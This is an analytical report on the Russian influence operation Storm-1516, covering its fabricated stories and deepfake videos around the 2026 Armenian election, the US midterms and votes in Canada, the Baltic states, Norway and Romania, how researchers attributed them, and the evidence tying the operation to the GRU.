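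Armenia's place as the top target is less certain. It applies only to the last year or so, because Ukraine was the main target in Bloomberg's count since August 2023. Hungary would also rank ahead of Armenia if each of Bloomberg's several dozen items about Hungary was a separate story.

The ranking also depends on how researchers treat R-FBI, which ISD counts as a separate operation. From December 2025 to March 2026, gnidaproject lists 15 fabrications about Ukraine and 10 about Armenia, but it describes 8 of the Ukrainian ones as joint work with R-FBI. Without those, Armenia leads by 10 to 7. In April and May, the last two months before the vote, Armenia led by 14 to 8 even with the joint campaigns included, so ISD's judgement is best supported for that period.

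### How far Armenian media resisted

Russian media have long had a large audience in Armenia. In a 2024 survey by Internews, a media development organisation, 47 percent of respondents said they used Russian television for news. DFRLab's *How Russian content sought to influence Armenia’s electoral information space* (2026) tested whether Armenian outlets passed on more Russian material as the election approached.

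The researchers compared nine mainstream outlets, chosen for their audience, with nine pro-Russian ones, chosen for their ownership, political ties and coverage. They examined articles from January to early June in both 2025 and 2026. One program counted the sources that each article cited or linked to. Another compared the meaning of texts across languages to find passages copied or translated without attribution, and recorded which group had published them first.

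In the mainstream outlets, direct citations of Russian-origin content fell from 44 to 23 per 1,000 articles, while citations of Western sources rose from 60 to about 160. The pro-Russian outlets published about 16 percent more articles, and their citations of Russian outlets rose from roughly 64 to 78 per 1,000.

Some Russian material still got through. The researchers found 1,255 word-for-word matches in 2026, slightly fewer than the year before. About 60 percent of this material was ordinary copy from Russian news agencies, but the share from state media such as Sputnik and RT rose from 13 to 24 percent, so the material was more political than before.

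The divide was similar on Telegram. Armenia's 100 most popular news and politics channels mentioned ten pro-Russian channels 46 percent more often, but most of the mentions came from five Russia-aligned channels. DFRLab also found 104 automated accounts, which wrote less than 2 percent of the comments it examined.

The study is good evidence that mainstream newsrooms relied less on Russian media, but weaker evidence that they rejected Storm-1516's fabrications, because the operation hides where its stories come from. An article citing OdaTV or courrierfrance24.fr would not normally count as citing a Russian outlet. The text comparison might catch such an article, but only if it closely matched something in the pro-Russian group. Mediamax's mistake shows that a respectable newsroom could repeat one of these stories without citing a Russian source. DFRLab also acknowledges that outlets may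 have advanced pro-Russian narratives without leaving a traceable link.

### The response and the result

The Armenian government answered several of the stories. Pashinyan's office denied OdaTV's false report about surrendering territory, according to Armenpress' *Latest disinformation campaign targeting Armenia linked to Russian propaganda*. His press secretary, Nazeli Baghdasaryan, refuted the pride parade story on Facebook. Journalists at CivilNet and the fact-checking site fip.am debunked many others. Later, a fake Euronews video falsely claimed that Pashinyan had assaulted Baghdasaryan.

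The authorities also asked European partners for help. The EU allocated €15 million to strengthen Armenia's resilience, partly against disinformation, according to JAMnews' *Armenia under pressure from hybrid attacks*.

On 17 April US senators Jeanne Shaheen and Thom Tillis urged Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, to devote resources to countering Russian interference in the election, The Insider reported. Neither company owns X, where the operators were most visible. On Facebook, which Meta owns, gnidaproject still found ads for Storm-1516's stories in the second half of May.

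Pashinyan won and remained prime minister. CheckFirst's *Noise without effect*, a summary of Marinier and Châtelet's study, puts turnout at nearly 59 percent of eligible voters and concludes from the result that foreign disinformation had a limited impact. RUSI's *Armenia’s Election* adds that the vote left Pashinyan with a weakened mandate.

Pashinyan won, so Storm-1516's campaign did not have a large enough effect to defeat him, though it may have reduced his party's vote. The party had a clear lead in a poll before the election, but 43 percent of respondents were undecided or declined to answer, so there is no firm baseline for measuring any such loss. Anger over Nagorno-Karabakh or the dispute with the Church could equally explain his weaker mandate.

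Other Russian efforts make Storm-1516's share even harder to isolate. More than 100 of about 500 Matryoshka posts that ISD collected between January and early May targeted Armenia. Evrazia, a Russian organisation under US, EU and British sanctions, operated freely in Armenia, according to DFRLab's *From Chisinau to Yerevan* (2026). Reuters reported an alleged plan to bring in 100,000 Armenians living in Russia to vote against Pashinyan. gnidaproject considers that number unrealistic but found an activist offering to pay for tickets.

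Storm-1516 kept targeting Armenia after the vote, whereas it had left Moldova and Hungary alone after theirs. Within three weeks it turned to Firebird, an AI data centre that American and Armenian partners were building in the town of Hrazdan. Recorded Future, which uses the name CopyCop for the whole operation, documented three fabrications. On 24 June a fake TechCrunch video warned of an imminent earthquake, and on 30 June a fake Gizmodo report questioned the site's power supply. In July a video posing as an Iranian military message threatened to strike the building. The earthquake video drew little attention, but the fake Iranian message had more than 1.6 million views.

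## The United States midterm elections of November 2026

After spreading false warnings about the American-backed Firebird data centre in Armenia, Storm-1516 turned to American voters again in October 2026. The midterm elections on 3 November had been an obvious target since at least April, when Bloomberg published its investigation. The operators had already interfered in the 2024 presidential race, and the new Congress would have a say in American support for Ukraine.

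Republicans held the Senate by 53 seats to 47. Democrats needed a net gain of four seats to take control, because Vice President JD Vance could break a tie, according to Stevenson's *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* (2026). The fabrications attributed to Storm-1516 targeted three Democrats running for Republican-held seats: James Talarico in Texas, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Troy Jackson in Maine. Vance held the Ohio seat before he became vice president.

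### What US intelligence expected

By September, US intelligence officials had concluded in classified assessments that the Kremlin had authorised a new online campaign to deepen divisions among Americans. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) summarises a New York Times report of 18 September on these assessments. Officials had found no evidence that Russia was trying to compromise voting equipment. They were also watching Iran and China. Of the three countries, China had so far been the least visibly active.

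The officials told the Times that the Russian campaign looked less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones. They said this a month before the first known Storm-1516 video of the campaign appeared. The new activity the Times described in September came from Matryoshka.

On 21 October, Democrats Jim Himes and Mark Warner told reporters about a newer classified report they had received that week. Himes is the most senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, and Warner is vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee. According to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026), the report said that Moscow was using AI tools to undermine trust in individual candidates and in the elections as a whole.

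In NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), Himes called the situation "a carnival" and said Russia was trying everything to create a sense of chaos. But he saw no sign that any foreign country had the ability or intention to interfere with the voting itself. He and Warner also said the report showed that Russia opposed candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine.

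### The false accusation against James Talarico

Early voting in Texas opened on 19 October. The next day, an X account posted two videos in which a man posing as a former pupil of Talarico, who used to be a schoolteacher, falsely accused him of sexual abuse. The operators had used the same plot against Tim Walz in October 2024.

The account was a month old and had few followers. Its profile listed the United States as its location, but X had publicly flagged that the account might be using a proxy, such as a virtual private network, which can hide a user's real location.

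NPR's account of how the videos spread closely matches the operation's usual pattern. Fifteen accounts, which Darren Linvill of Clemson flagged as bots, shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos in new posts. Researchers said all three had spread Storm-1516's stories before, and one had advertised on X for paid partnerships. Other accounts then shared the three accounts' posts in replies to politicians and journalists.

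If the bots had as few followers as such accounts usually do, they can't have reached many people directly. They may have served to make the first post look popular or to push it up in X's recommendations. The replies to journalists had a clearer purpose, since a reporter who asked the campaign about the claim could have turned it into news.

One of the two videos had roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to Alethea. Meduza cites a higher NBC News figure of more than 1.3 million views for a single post, which NBC may have recorded later. The most viewed post of the 2024 video against Walz drew about four times as many within a day.

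By late on 21 October, X had suspended the account that first posted the videos and one of the three large accounts. The other two had deleted their posts. X told users little more than that the accounts had broken its rules. Copies were still online on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares, according to *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by MPR News.

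The real former pupil told the fact-checking site Lead Stories on 21 October that he was not the man in the videos. Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, blamed "AI deepfakes, foreign bots, and conspiracy theories". He said powerful people were slandering Talarico because they could not beat him with the truth.

### How researchers reached their attribution

Linvill linked the new material to Storm-1516 mainly because he found that the accounts sharing it had also shared the operation's earlier stories. The format was also consistent with the operation. Linvill considers face-swapped actors one of its hallmarks, and the man in the Texas videos appeared under the name and likeness of a real person.

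Graphika, a company that analyses online communities, concluded that the videos were probably made with AI. On 21 October it attributed them to Storm-1516 with high confidence, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue agreed, according to *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) by YAC News, a campaigning site. NBC News also listed Alethea among the groups that identified the operation.

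Hany Farid, now at Dartmouth College, thought the Talarico video was likely AI-generated and called it consistent with earlier disinformation released close to an election. He had found no clear sign of AI generation in the 2024 video against Walz. The new videos therefore seem to repeat an earlier tactic with better tools. It is less clear whether AI generated the whole scene or only replaced an actor's face.

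The agreement between these groups is reassuring, but their findings aren't independent proof because they studied the same videos and the same accounts on X. The published explanations mention no fake website, server or payment that would lead back to the operators, whereas VIGINUM had traced the fake Ensemble site in France through its servers.

Storm-1516 is by far the most likely source, even without technical evidence from the operators' own systems. The early spreaders, the face-swapped witness and the near-copy of the Walz story all support this attribution, and an imitator would have needed access to much of the same distribution network. Evidence from accounts had misled researchers about REST Media in Moldova, but here the attribution doesn't depend on accounts alone.

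### Real newscasts with false voices

On 26 October, the X account X_Global_tv posted a one-minute clip that looked like a report by Cleveland 19, a real television station in Ohio. It falsely claimed that former members of Sherrod Brown's staff had accused him of sexual assault.

Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found the original segment, broadcast on 21 October, about an attack advertisement against Amy Acton, a candidate for governor. The newsreader began, "Also breaking now," and said that the station was learning more about the story. The fake used the same opening, then switched to a computer-generated voice talking about Brown. Both versions showed the same time and temperature in the corner of the screen.

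A detection tool rated the speech in the fake 88.4 percent likely to be AI-generated. Such scores can be wrong, so the original broadcast is much better evidence. Lead Stories also searched the station's website and found no report of the allegations.

The clip used the names and photographs of real former staff members. One of them, who had interned for Brown several years earlier, told the Associated Press that any claims attributed to her were "completely made up." She was upset about the damage to her reputation and Brown's. The operators had harmed private citizens in this way before, but the Brown video involved several at once.

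Cleveland 19 and its newsreader are real, so checking the federal register of stations would not have exposed the Brown video. That check had helped reporters expose the invented station KBSF-TV in 2024. To verify the Brown video, a viewer would have had to look for the report itself. Farid still called the clip a "fairly low-tech fake," since the operators needed only a recording of a newscast and a synthetic voice.

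A larger account, ROYALMRBADNEWS, shared the video more than seven and a half hours after X_Global_tv did, a delay similar to the one in Texas. X later suspended X_Global_tv.

The Gnida Project attributed the video to Storm-1516 on the day it appeared. NewsGuard did the same on 27 October, citing the video's format and the way it spread. The format alone would not have been enough to identify Storm-1516, because Matryoshka also imitates real outlets. The two operations differ in how their content is amplified, and Linvill's finding about the accounts, which covered both the Talarico and Brown videos, supports NewsGuard's conclusion.

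On 28 October, the X account ALERTX360 posted a similar fake about Troy Jackson, who has worked as a logger. The post imitated a report by WABI, a Maine television station, and falsely claimed that Jackson had threatened to attack members of his staff with an axe.

Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) published the station's denial the next day. WABI's general manager, Kim Petry, said the video was fabricated and seemed to use a synthetic voice, and that the station had asked X to remove it. A detection tool put the likelihood of being AI-generated at 99.1 percent for the speech but only 12.3 percent for the visuals. Those scores are consistent with genuine footage that had a false voice dubbed over it.

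The evidence linking the Jackson video to Storm-1516 is weaker. Lead Stories did not attribute it to anyone. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) attributes it and the other two to the operation. The method and timing make that plausible, since the Brown video had appeared two days earlier. But dubbing a newscast takes little skill, and by 28 October anyone could have copied the idea from coverage of the Brown fake.

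The choice of Jackson is also hard to reconcile with what Himes and Warner said about Russia's aims. His opponent, the Republican senator Susan Collins, had voted for aid to Ukraine, so a story that hurt Jackson would have helped a supporter of Ukraine. If Storm-1516 made the video, the operators presumably cared more about which party controlled the Senate than about Collins's record. All three known targets were Democrats, although the classified report described opposition to Ukraine's supporters in both parties.

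Republican candidates stood to gain from the videos, but YAC News, which is openly hostile to Trump, says no published evidence shows contact between the operation and Trump's campaign or any Republican body. The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to the Associated Press and has denied interfering in past American elections.

### Matryoshka's celebrity deepfakes

In early September, the Bot Blocker project, which tracks pro-Russian bots, warned about another set of fake videos, in which deepfakes of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher urged people not to vote for Democrats. It attributed the videos to Matryoshka.

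Matryoshka targeted far more races than Storm-1516 is known to have targeted. In two waves in September, it spread videos on X and Bluesky with false or unsubstantiated claims about Democratic Senate candidates, on subjects including corruption, antisemitism, and gay and transgender rights. Some of the videos imitated CNN, the BBC and The New York Times. The targets included Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia and candidates in eight other states, among them Texas, Ohio and Maine. Voters in those three states may therefore have seen fakes from both operations about the same candidate.

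The two operations' view counts should not be added together. Bloomberg found that Matryoshka's clips could gain up to 200,000 views in their first hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. It concluded that fake engagement had inflated the figures.

The Talarico video spread differently, because accounts with large followings shared it in a second stage. That makes a real audience more likely, though it doesn't prove that all 857,000 views were genuine. The published reports don't include enough figures on likes and reposts for the comparison that exposed Matryoshka's numbers.

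News coverage sometimes obscured this distinction. Meduza wrote in its headline that US intelligence had blamed Russia for the celebrity deepfakes, but its article cited the Bot Blocker project for the attribution to Matryoshka. Himes and Warner described a broader Russian campaign, so their remarks are not an official attribution of any particular celebrity clip or of the videos about Talarico and Brown.

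### Who warned voters

In 2024, ODNI, the FBI and CISA jointly told the public that Russia was behind several Storm-1516 videos, in one case within a day of the video's appearance. In 2025, the Trump administration closed or cut the teams that had done much of this work.

Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force on 5 February 2025. The task force had investigated covert foreign campaigns and shared information about them with technology companies. Bondi wrote in a memo that the decision would free resources for "more pressing priorities" and end the risk of further "weaponization" of the justice system.

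That month, CISA put employees who had worked on election security and disinformation on leave while it reviewed that work. It also stopped funding a network that state and local election officials used to share information about threats. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, argued that CISA had strayed from its main job of protecting infrastructure against cyberattacks.

In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced deep cuts at ODNI that included its Foreign Malign Influence Center. The centre had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on election interference and their warnings to the public. Gabbard said it was redundant because other intelligence offices already followed the same threats, and that the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing free speech.

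The State Department also closed its office against foreign disinformation in April 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused it of spending millions of dollars to silence Americans. The office had succeeded the Global Engagement Center, whose legal authority expired in December 2024 when Congress did not renew it. The office worked on foreign propaganda abroad and did not warn American voters about fakes, so its closure matters less to the comparison with 2024.

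The administration's complaint about censorship was based on a real dispute. During the 2020 election and the Covid-19 pandemic, federal officials had flagged posts, including some by Americans, to social media companies. Two states and several users sued. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the officials had violated free speech rights.

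The objection is much weaker against the joint statements of 2024, in which the agencies publicly identified particular videos as Russian and did not order anyone to delete them. The administration could have banned private requests to platforms and kept the public warnings. Gabbard's argument about duplication would be stronger if another office had taken over those warnings.

There is little sign that any federal agency publicly attributed the October videos. NPR's and the Associated Press's reports on the videos mention no such attribution, and CISA did not respond when the Associated Press asked about them. The intelligence agencies were evidently still collecting information, since they had briefed Congress, but the public learned of their findings from unnamed officials and from two Democrats who described a document the public could not read.

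This left the job of exposing particular fakes to Clemson, Graphika, Alethea, NewsGuard, the Gnida Project, Lead Stories and the people whose names or broadcasts the operators had misused. Graphika attributed the Talarico videos a day after they appeared, and the Gnida Project attributed the Brown clip in less than a day. The US government had taken six days to attribute the equivalent video about Walz.

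So the cuts don't seem to have made voters wait much longer for information in these cases, but voters did lose an official source with access to secret intelligence. Researchers can compare accounts and video styles, but they can't intercept messages between the operators and their sponsors. An official statement can also reach people who have never heard of Graphika, and local election officials can cite it when they answer rumours.

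Himes and Warner are Democrats, and all of the known Storm-1516 videos attacked Democrats, so Republican voters had an easy reason to dismiss the two men's warning as campaigning. The 2024 warnings also came from a Democratic administration and concerned fakes that mostly hurt Democrats, but three federal agencies issued them, and local Republicans in Bucks County had confirmed that the video of torn ballots was false. No comparable Republican rejection of the Talarico video is known.

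### Polling day and the results

Researchers told NPR in October that they expected Storm-1516 and other groups to turn to false claims about voting and ballot counting around election day. The operators had done so in earlier elections in the United States, Germany and Moldova. Researchers are not known to have attributed any fabrication about election day in 2026 to Storm-1516.

A fault in a ballot-scanning system in Westchester County, New York, led to baseless claims that Democrats or their allies were suppressing Republican votes. The area's Republican congressman, who was seeking re-election, said there had been "no shenanigans," according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Midterm Polls* (2026), an Associated Press report. In Fulton County, Georgia, some voters reported text messages with false information about changes to their polling places. Election watchdogs said it was unclear who had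 sent the messages or whether the senders had meant to deceive.

Neither case has a known connection to Storm-1516. In Westchester, an ordinary technical fault was enough to start a rumour about stolen votes. The group may also have released a fake video about the vote that nobody traced. Federal agencies issued fewer warnings than in 2024, so the lack of a public attribution is weaker evidence that no such video existed than it would have been then.

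All three Democrats won. Talarico beat the Republican Ken Paxton to become the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since 1988, according to *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026). CNN projected Brown's victory in Ohio when he led Senator Jon Husted by 48.5 to 46.6 percent with 88 percent of the estimated vote counted.

Jackson led Collins by about five points with 68 percent of the vote counted, according to Stanton's *Troy Jackson beats Susan Collins, ousting Maine GOP veteran* (2026). Kail's *Susan Collins concedes race to Troy Jackson in stunning political upset* (2026) reported that Collins had conceded. Before Jackson, Democrats had nominated Graham Platner, whose campaign had faced real controversies over a tattoo resembling a Nazi symbol and old Reddit posts.

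All three won despite the videos. Ohio was the closest race in these partial counts, so a small effect would have mattered most there. But Trump had carried the state by 11.2 points in 2024, and Brown's lead in the count meant a shift of about 13 points from that result. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, had said before the vote that the biggest factor was the fall in Trump's popularity. With a shift that large, nobody could tell from the result whether a one-minute video had lost Brown a few thousand votes.

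No public assessment of the videos' effect on these races is known. Linvill thinks such fakes rarely persuade anyone and mainly reinforce what people already believe. Lisa Kaplan, Alethea's founder, thinks posts in the last days of a campaign are meant less to change opinions than to affect turnout by stirring up anger or fear. If she is right, a survey that asked only voters why they chose a candidate would miss anyone the videos had persuaded to stay home.

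## Canada, Norway, Romania and the Baltic states: weaker links to a vote

Storm-1516's known work in Canada, Norway, Romania and the Baltic states is harder to classify as election interference than the false videos released before the American midterms, which named candidates and appeared in the last two weeks of the campaign. Canada, Norway and Romania held national votes in 2025, and Latvia held one in October 2026, but the operators' stories barely mentioned any of them. Whether these countries belong on a list like Bloomberg's, which has at least seven, depends on what the list is meant to count.

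The list of targeted countries is longest when it is based on fake websites. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes at least 200 new sites to the operation between January and September 2025. They include invented local newspapers in the United States, France, Canada and Norway. A fictional fact-checking organisation called Truefact also had web addresses for Mexico, Spain and Turkey, and one for Africa with articles in Swahili.

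Of the 35 American-themed sites the operators registered on 29 January 2025, only six had carried an invented story or attracted any mention on social media by September. The others republished rewritten news. Recorded Future thinks the operators keep such sites in reserve until they have a story to place. A fake Norwegian newspaper therefore shows that they could target Norway, but not that they tried to influence its election.

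Counting the places where the stories are set would also be misleading, because a story set in one country can target a politician in another. In June 2025 the operators falsely accused Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, of illegally killing a polar bear on a hunting trip to Canada. According to Daly, the "Inuit guide" in the video was Johannes Lampe, president of the Inuit government of Nunatsiavut, in a 2023 recording taken out of context.

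### The "Alberta Separatist" website

On 2 May 2025, four days after Canada's federal election, someone registered albertaseparatist.com. The site posed as a grassroots movement for the independence of Alberta, an oil-producing province in western Canada. Matching accounts on TikTok, YouTube and another social network began posting within days. They accused the federal government of "systematic theft" of Alberta's wealth to benefit poorer provinces such as Quebec.

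Recorded Future judged that CopyCop "likely" operated the site, because it shared infrastructure with the network's other websites and resembled them. However, the site had its own social media accounts, which CopyCop's sites rarely have. The company interpreted the accounts as a change in tactics, but they could equally be a reason to doubt the attribution.

The company wrote that CopyCop was "almost certainly" trying to exploit support for independence in Alberta, but only that it "likely" ran albertaseparatist.com. The claim about Alberta depends on that site, because the only other Canadian site the company identified, torontojournal.ca, had promoted a false story about Merz. The motive therefore can't be more certain than CopyCop's control of albertaseparatist.com.

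Later accounts dropped some of this caution. In a 2026 report on foreign interference in Alberta, Kolga, Phillips and colleagues cited Recorded Future for two websites "attributed to Russian operations" that promoted separatism, although Recorded Future had described only one as separatist. St. Denis (2026) repeated the attribution in *Report Warns of Russian and US Disinformation Campaigns on Alberta Separatism*, an article for the Canadian news site The Tyee. Both accounts rely on Recorded Future's attribution, so they do not independently confirm it.

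The content was also unusual for Storm-1516. Kolga and colleagues found conspiracy theories and anti-LGBTQ material along with the separatist articles. One article asked which country would first recognise an independent Alberta. Another, citing a University of Calgary paper, claimed that the federal government stole $20,000 a year from every family in the province. The paper's figure was based on a historical average up to 2018 and was not an annual bill. Both articles are slanted, but neither has the fake witness or forged document of a typical Storm-1516 scandal. Few people seem to have engaged with the site or its accounts on any platform.

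The site appeared too late for the federal election and long before any vote on independence. Alberta's election agency opened a petition for a referendum in January 2026, and organisers needed about 178,000 signatures by May. The Deep Dive's *Russia, US Exploit Alberta Separatist Debate as October Referendum Looms, Report Warns* put the expected vote in October 2026, 17 months after the site was registered. A vote to leave would not have made Alberta independent automatically, because Canadian law requires a clear majority on a clear question, followed by constitutional negotiations.

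The copies of the site that Kolga and colleagues reproduced date from August 2025, before the petition existed. Calls for a referendum were already circulating that spring, so the operators may have been preparing for one. Kolga and colleagues expected the referendum to bring false claims about rejected signatures, voting by non-citizens and miscounted ballots, but did not report that Storm-1516 had made any.

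Others also promoted secession. Between 24 December 2025 and 25 April 2026, the Canadian section of the Pravda network carried 67 articles about Alberta or about Canada becoming the "51st state" of the US, compared with 14 mentioning Ontario, a much more populous province. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Slopaganda* describes a group of inauthentic YouTube channels that urged Albertans to secede. The only person the researchers could identify was a voice actor in Pennsylvania, and they could not determine who ran the channels or why. Fake Alberta separatist content is therefore not necessarily Russian, let alone made by Storm-1516.

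The separatist movement originated within Canada. Support for separation had reached 27 percent by April 2026, and Kolga and colleagues trace that support to real grievances over energy policy, regulation and relations with the federal government.

### Four false stories about the Baltic states

The timing fits an election much better in the Baltic case. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) documents four false stories that spread between 30 July and 17 August 2026, before Latvia elected a new parliament on 3 October.

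DFRLab linked the stories to Storm-1516 based on the X accounts that posted them and the use of cloned media websites and logos. One account, ROYALMRBADNEWS, posted two of the stories early on. Recorded Future had already listed it among the accounts that spread the false nuclear-waste story about Armenia, and it later shared the fake newscast about Sherrod Brown in October. However, DFRLab says the accounts "initiated or joined in" spreading the four stories. Joining in is weaker evidence of a link to Storm-1516 than initiating, as the confusion over REST Media in Moldova showed.

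Fact-checkers examined two false stories from those weeks. Both are probably among DFRLab's four, since the dates and methods match. On 6 August, a copy of the military news site The Defense Post reported that a Ukrainian attack drone had been shot down near Estonia's Ämari air base and that its debris had damaged two Portuguese F-16 fighters. The operators had registered the copy's address three days earlier.

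The Portuguese fighters were no longer on duty there, as Portugal had handed the mission to the Turkish air force on 31 July, according to the Ukrainian fact-checking site StopFake (2026). The video combined AI-generated wreckage with genuine NATO footage from 2025. Propastop, a group of Estonian fact-checkers, found that the forgers had started from a real Defense Post article about an anti-submarine system and left its headline in the page's code. The real site's address appeared in the code 45 times and the fake site's five times.

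The story was believable because something similar had happened on 19 May, when a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone, probably Ukrainian, over Estonia. The debris fell in a marsh and hurt nobody. Western officials think Russian jamming pushes such drones off course.

The second story was a fake Euronews video claiming that a Ukrainian soldier had shot dead three NATO soldiers and then himself during an exercise in Latvia. The Latvian armed forces said on 14 August that no such incident had occurred. According to Polskie Radio's *Latvia debunks fake video alleging Ukrainian soldier killed NATO troops* (2026), one English-language post had 182,000 views, and a Polish post, which added that Polish soldiers were among the dead, had 52,000. The video also circulated on Telegram in Ukraine.

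These versions would have reached few Latvian voters. The Polish post was tailored to readers in Poland, and the F-16 story was set in Estonia, where the next parliamentary election is not due until March 2027. DFRLab concludes that the operators wanted to weaken international trust in the Baltic states' ability to defend themselves and support Ukraine. Its investigation came out while several NATO governments feared that Russia might be planning to test the alliance.

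The stories can still reasonably be treated as electoral. Latvia's previous prime minister, Evika Siliņa, had resigned in May after stray Ukrainian drones hit Latvian territory, and security dominated the campaign. A false story about dangerous Ukrainian drones or soldiers could influence a Latvian voter without mentioning a party. Euronews' *Fake NATO deaths, Epstein claims and drones* (2026) relays a report that broadly supports this view, finding that Russia-linked campaigns around the Latvian and Estonian elections focused less on candidates or voting than on confusing people about security.

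The argument would be stronger if the stories had circulated widely in Latvian or among Latvia's Russian speakers. Daily Baltic's *False claims about voting may target Latvian voters on election day* (2026) reports that, as of the morning of the election, Latvia's State Security Service had detected no broad, organised campaign in the country's information space to influence the vote. That doesn't contradict DFRLab, because a campaign aimed at English and Polish readers would mostly have taken place outside that space.

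Other Russian efforts concentrated on Latvia itself. *Baltic export*, an investigation for The Insider (Kanev, 2026), names a Kremlin official responsible for the Baltic states and the head of Russian foreign intelligence in Riga among those trying to influence the election.

The United List of Prime Minister Andris Kulbergs, who supports Ukraine and the EU, won with 35 percent of the vote, the highest share for any party since independence. Turnout was a record low of 51.79 percent, but it had been falling since 1993, when it was 89.9 percent. A Latvian party had also called for a boycott, so the low turnout should not be blamed on the fakes. The European Forum for Democracy and Solidarity's *Elections on the frontline of hybrid war* (2026) treats the vote as a failure for Russian interference. Applying that conclusion to Storm-1516 assumes that its operators were trying to change the result.

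### A Norwegian river and a Romanian journalist's name

In June 2025, a website posing as an environmental group published a video about the Nitelva, a river near Oslo. The video falsely claimed that high levels of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, had killed large numbers of animals. It also suggested that the contamination might force the cancellation of the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting on internet policy that Norway was hosting from 23 to 27 June.

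Daly lists the video among Storm-1516's stories and cites the Gnida Project, which thinks it was a response to the rejection of Russia's application to host the 2025 forum. Russia had claimed that the organisers had confirmed it as host, but Norway entered a bid in April 2023 and won.

The forum explains the timing and the plot much better than Norway's parliamentary election, which took place roughly three months later, on 8 September 2025. A pollution scandal could in principle have embarrassed the government before the vote.

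The Romanian case involves the stolen identity of Radu Dumitrescu, an editor at the news site Romania Insider. In May 2025, The Insider reported, citing the Gnida Project, that the fake site insider.eu.com had published an article under his name. The article falsely claimed that Ion Ceban, the mayor of Moldova's capital, had accused President Maia Sandu of embezzling $2.6 million in American aid, and it included an invented quotation from Ceban. Dumitrescu had often exposed Russian operations, which probably made his name more useful to the forgers.

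Romania reran its presidential election that May, with voting on the 4th and 18th. Its constitutional court had annulled the original vote in December 2024, after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu. But the article under Dumitrescu's name was about Moldovan politicians, so it belongs with the operation's campaign against Sandu before Moldova's vote in September.

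### A test for calling a campaign electoral

A campaign is more likely to have been aimed at a vote if it named a candidate or made claims about the voting process, appeared when it could affect the vote, and used the voters' language. A country can be listed as a target of Storm-1516 only if the operation was responsible for the campaign, so it also matters whether more than one group, each using its own evidence, attributed the campaign to Storm-1516.

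| Case | Candidate or voting process | Timing | Voters' language | Independent attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta website | No, but it promoted independence | After the federal election; 17 months before the expected referendum | Yes | No, others repeat Recorded Future |
| Baltic stories | Not in the two stories described here | Seven to nine weeks before Latvia's election | Mainly English and Polish | No, only DFRLab |
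| Norwegian river video | No | Three months before the election, but days or weeks before the forum | Unclear | No, only the Gnida Project |
| Article under a Romanian byline | No Romanian candidate | The month of Romania's presidential election | Probably English | No, others repeat the Gnida Project |

None of the four cases meets every condition of the test, but the test can be passed, as the Hungarian campaign shows. Its operators mentioned Péter Magyar by name, released most of their stories in the last weeks before the vote and bought ads for Hungarian readers. Several research groups also studied the campaign using their own data.

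The first question should carry the most weight, and the answer to it counts against all four cases here. The language of the posts matters less, because a story about rigged ballots is about an election whatever language it is written in. Most of the posts about Moldova and Armenia were in English, yet both campaigns attacked the countries' leaders and made false claims about how the elections were run.

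Alberta has the closest link to a vote, because the site addressed local people in their own language about a question they might soon vote on. If the operators later spread a false story about the petition or the ballots, the case for including Canada on the list would be much stronger. The Baltic stories fit better with Storm-1516's long campaign to reduce Western support for Ukraine, even though they appeared shortly before an election.

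## Who is held responsible, and the sanctions that followed

Western governments blame the GRU for Storm-1516. There is strong evidence that a GRU officer paid for John Mark Dougan's fake news sites and AI server in 2024. It is much less clear who runs the operation now and how closely the Kremlin supervises it.

### The officer and the think tank

Most of the public evidence about funding comes from more than 150 Russian documents that a European intelligence service obtained and shared with The Washington Post in 2024. They record payments from Yury Khoroshenky to Dougan's Moscow bank account from April 2022, and frequent meetings between the two men and Valery Korovin, head of the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a think tank. Khoroshenky called himself Khoroshevsky and posed as CGE's deputy director. Two European security officials told the Post his real name and said he served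 in the GRU's Unit 29155, which specialises in sabotage and political interference.

Khoroshenky also gave orders, once telling Dougan and other foreign journalists in Moscow to report "within one hour" that Russian troops had killed foreign mercenaries in Ukraine, and promising everyone a bonus. Korovin had been looking for this kind of work for years. In June 2019 he wrote to Russia's defence ministry proposing that CGE wage an internet war against the United States on American territory. According to Korovin's social media page, Vladimir Putin gave him a medal in 2023 for "carrying out special tasks."

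Alexander Dugin's role is harder to establish. Meduza reports that he is believed to have coordinated the spread of Storm-1516's stories. The Post describes his calls for a "geopolitical war" with America but reports no payments or instructions from him to Dougan.

The documents have two limitations. An intelligence service chose which ones to share, and it wanted to demonstrate the extent of Russian interference. The first payments came 16 months before the first known Storm-1516 fabrication, so they must have been for earlier work, such as Dougan's reports on the war. The 2024 payments for the server are much better evidence that the GRU supported Storm-1516 itself.

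The data hacked from Dougan's computers also show money from CGE and instructions from an undercover GRU officer. The two sets of records support each other, unless the same intelligence service was behind the hack.

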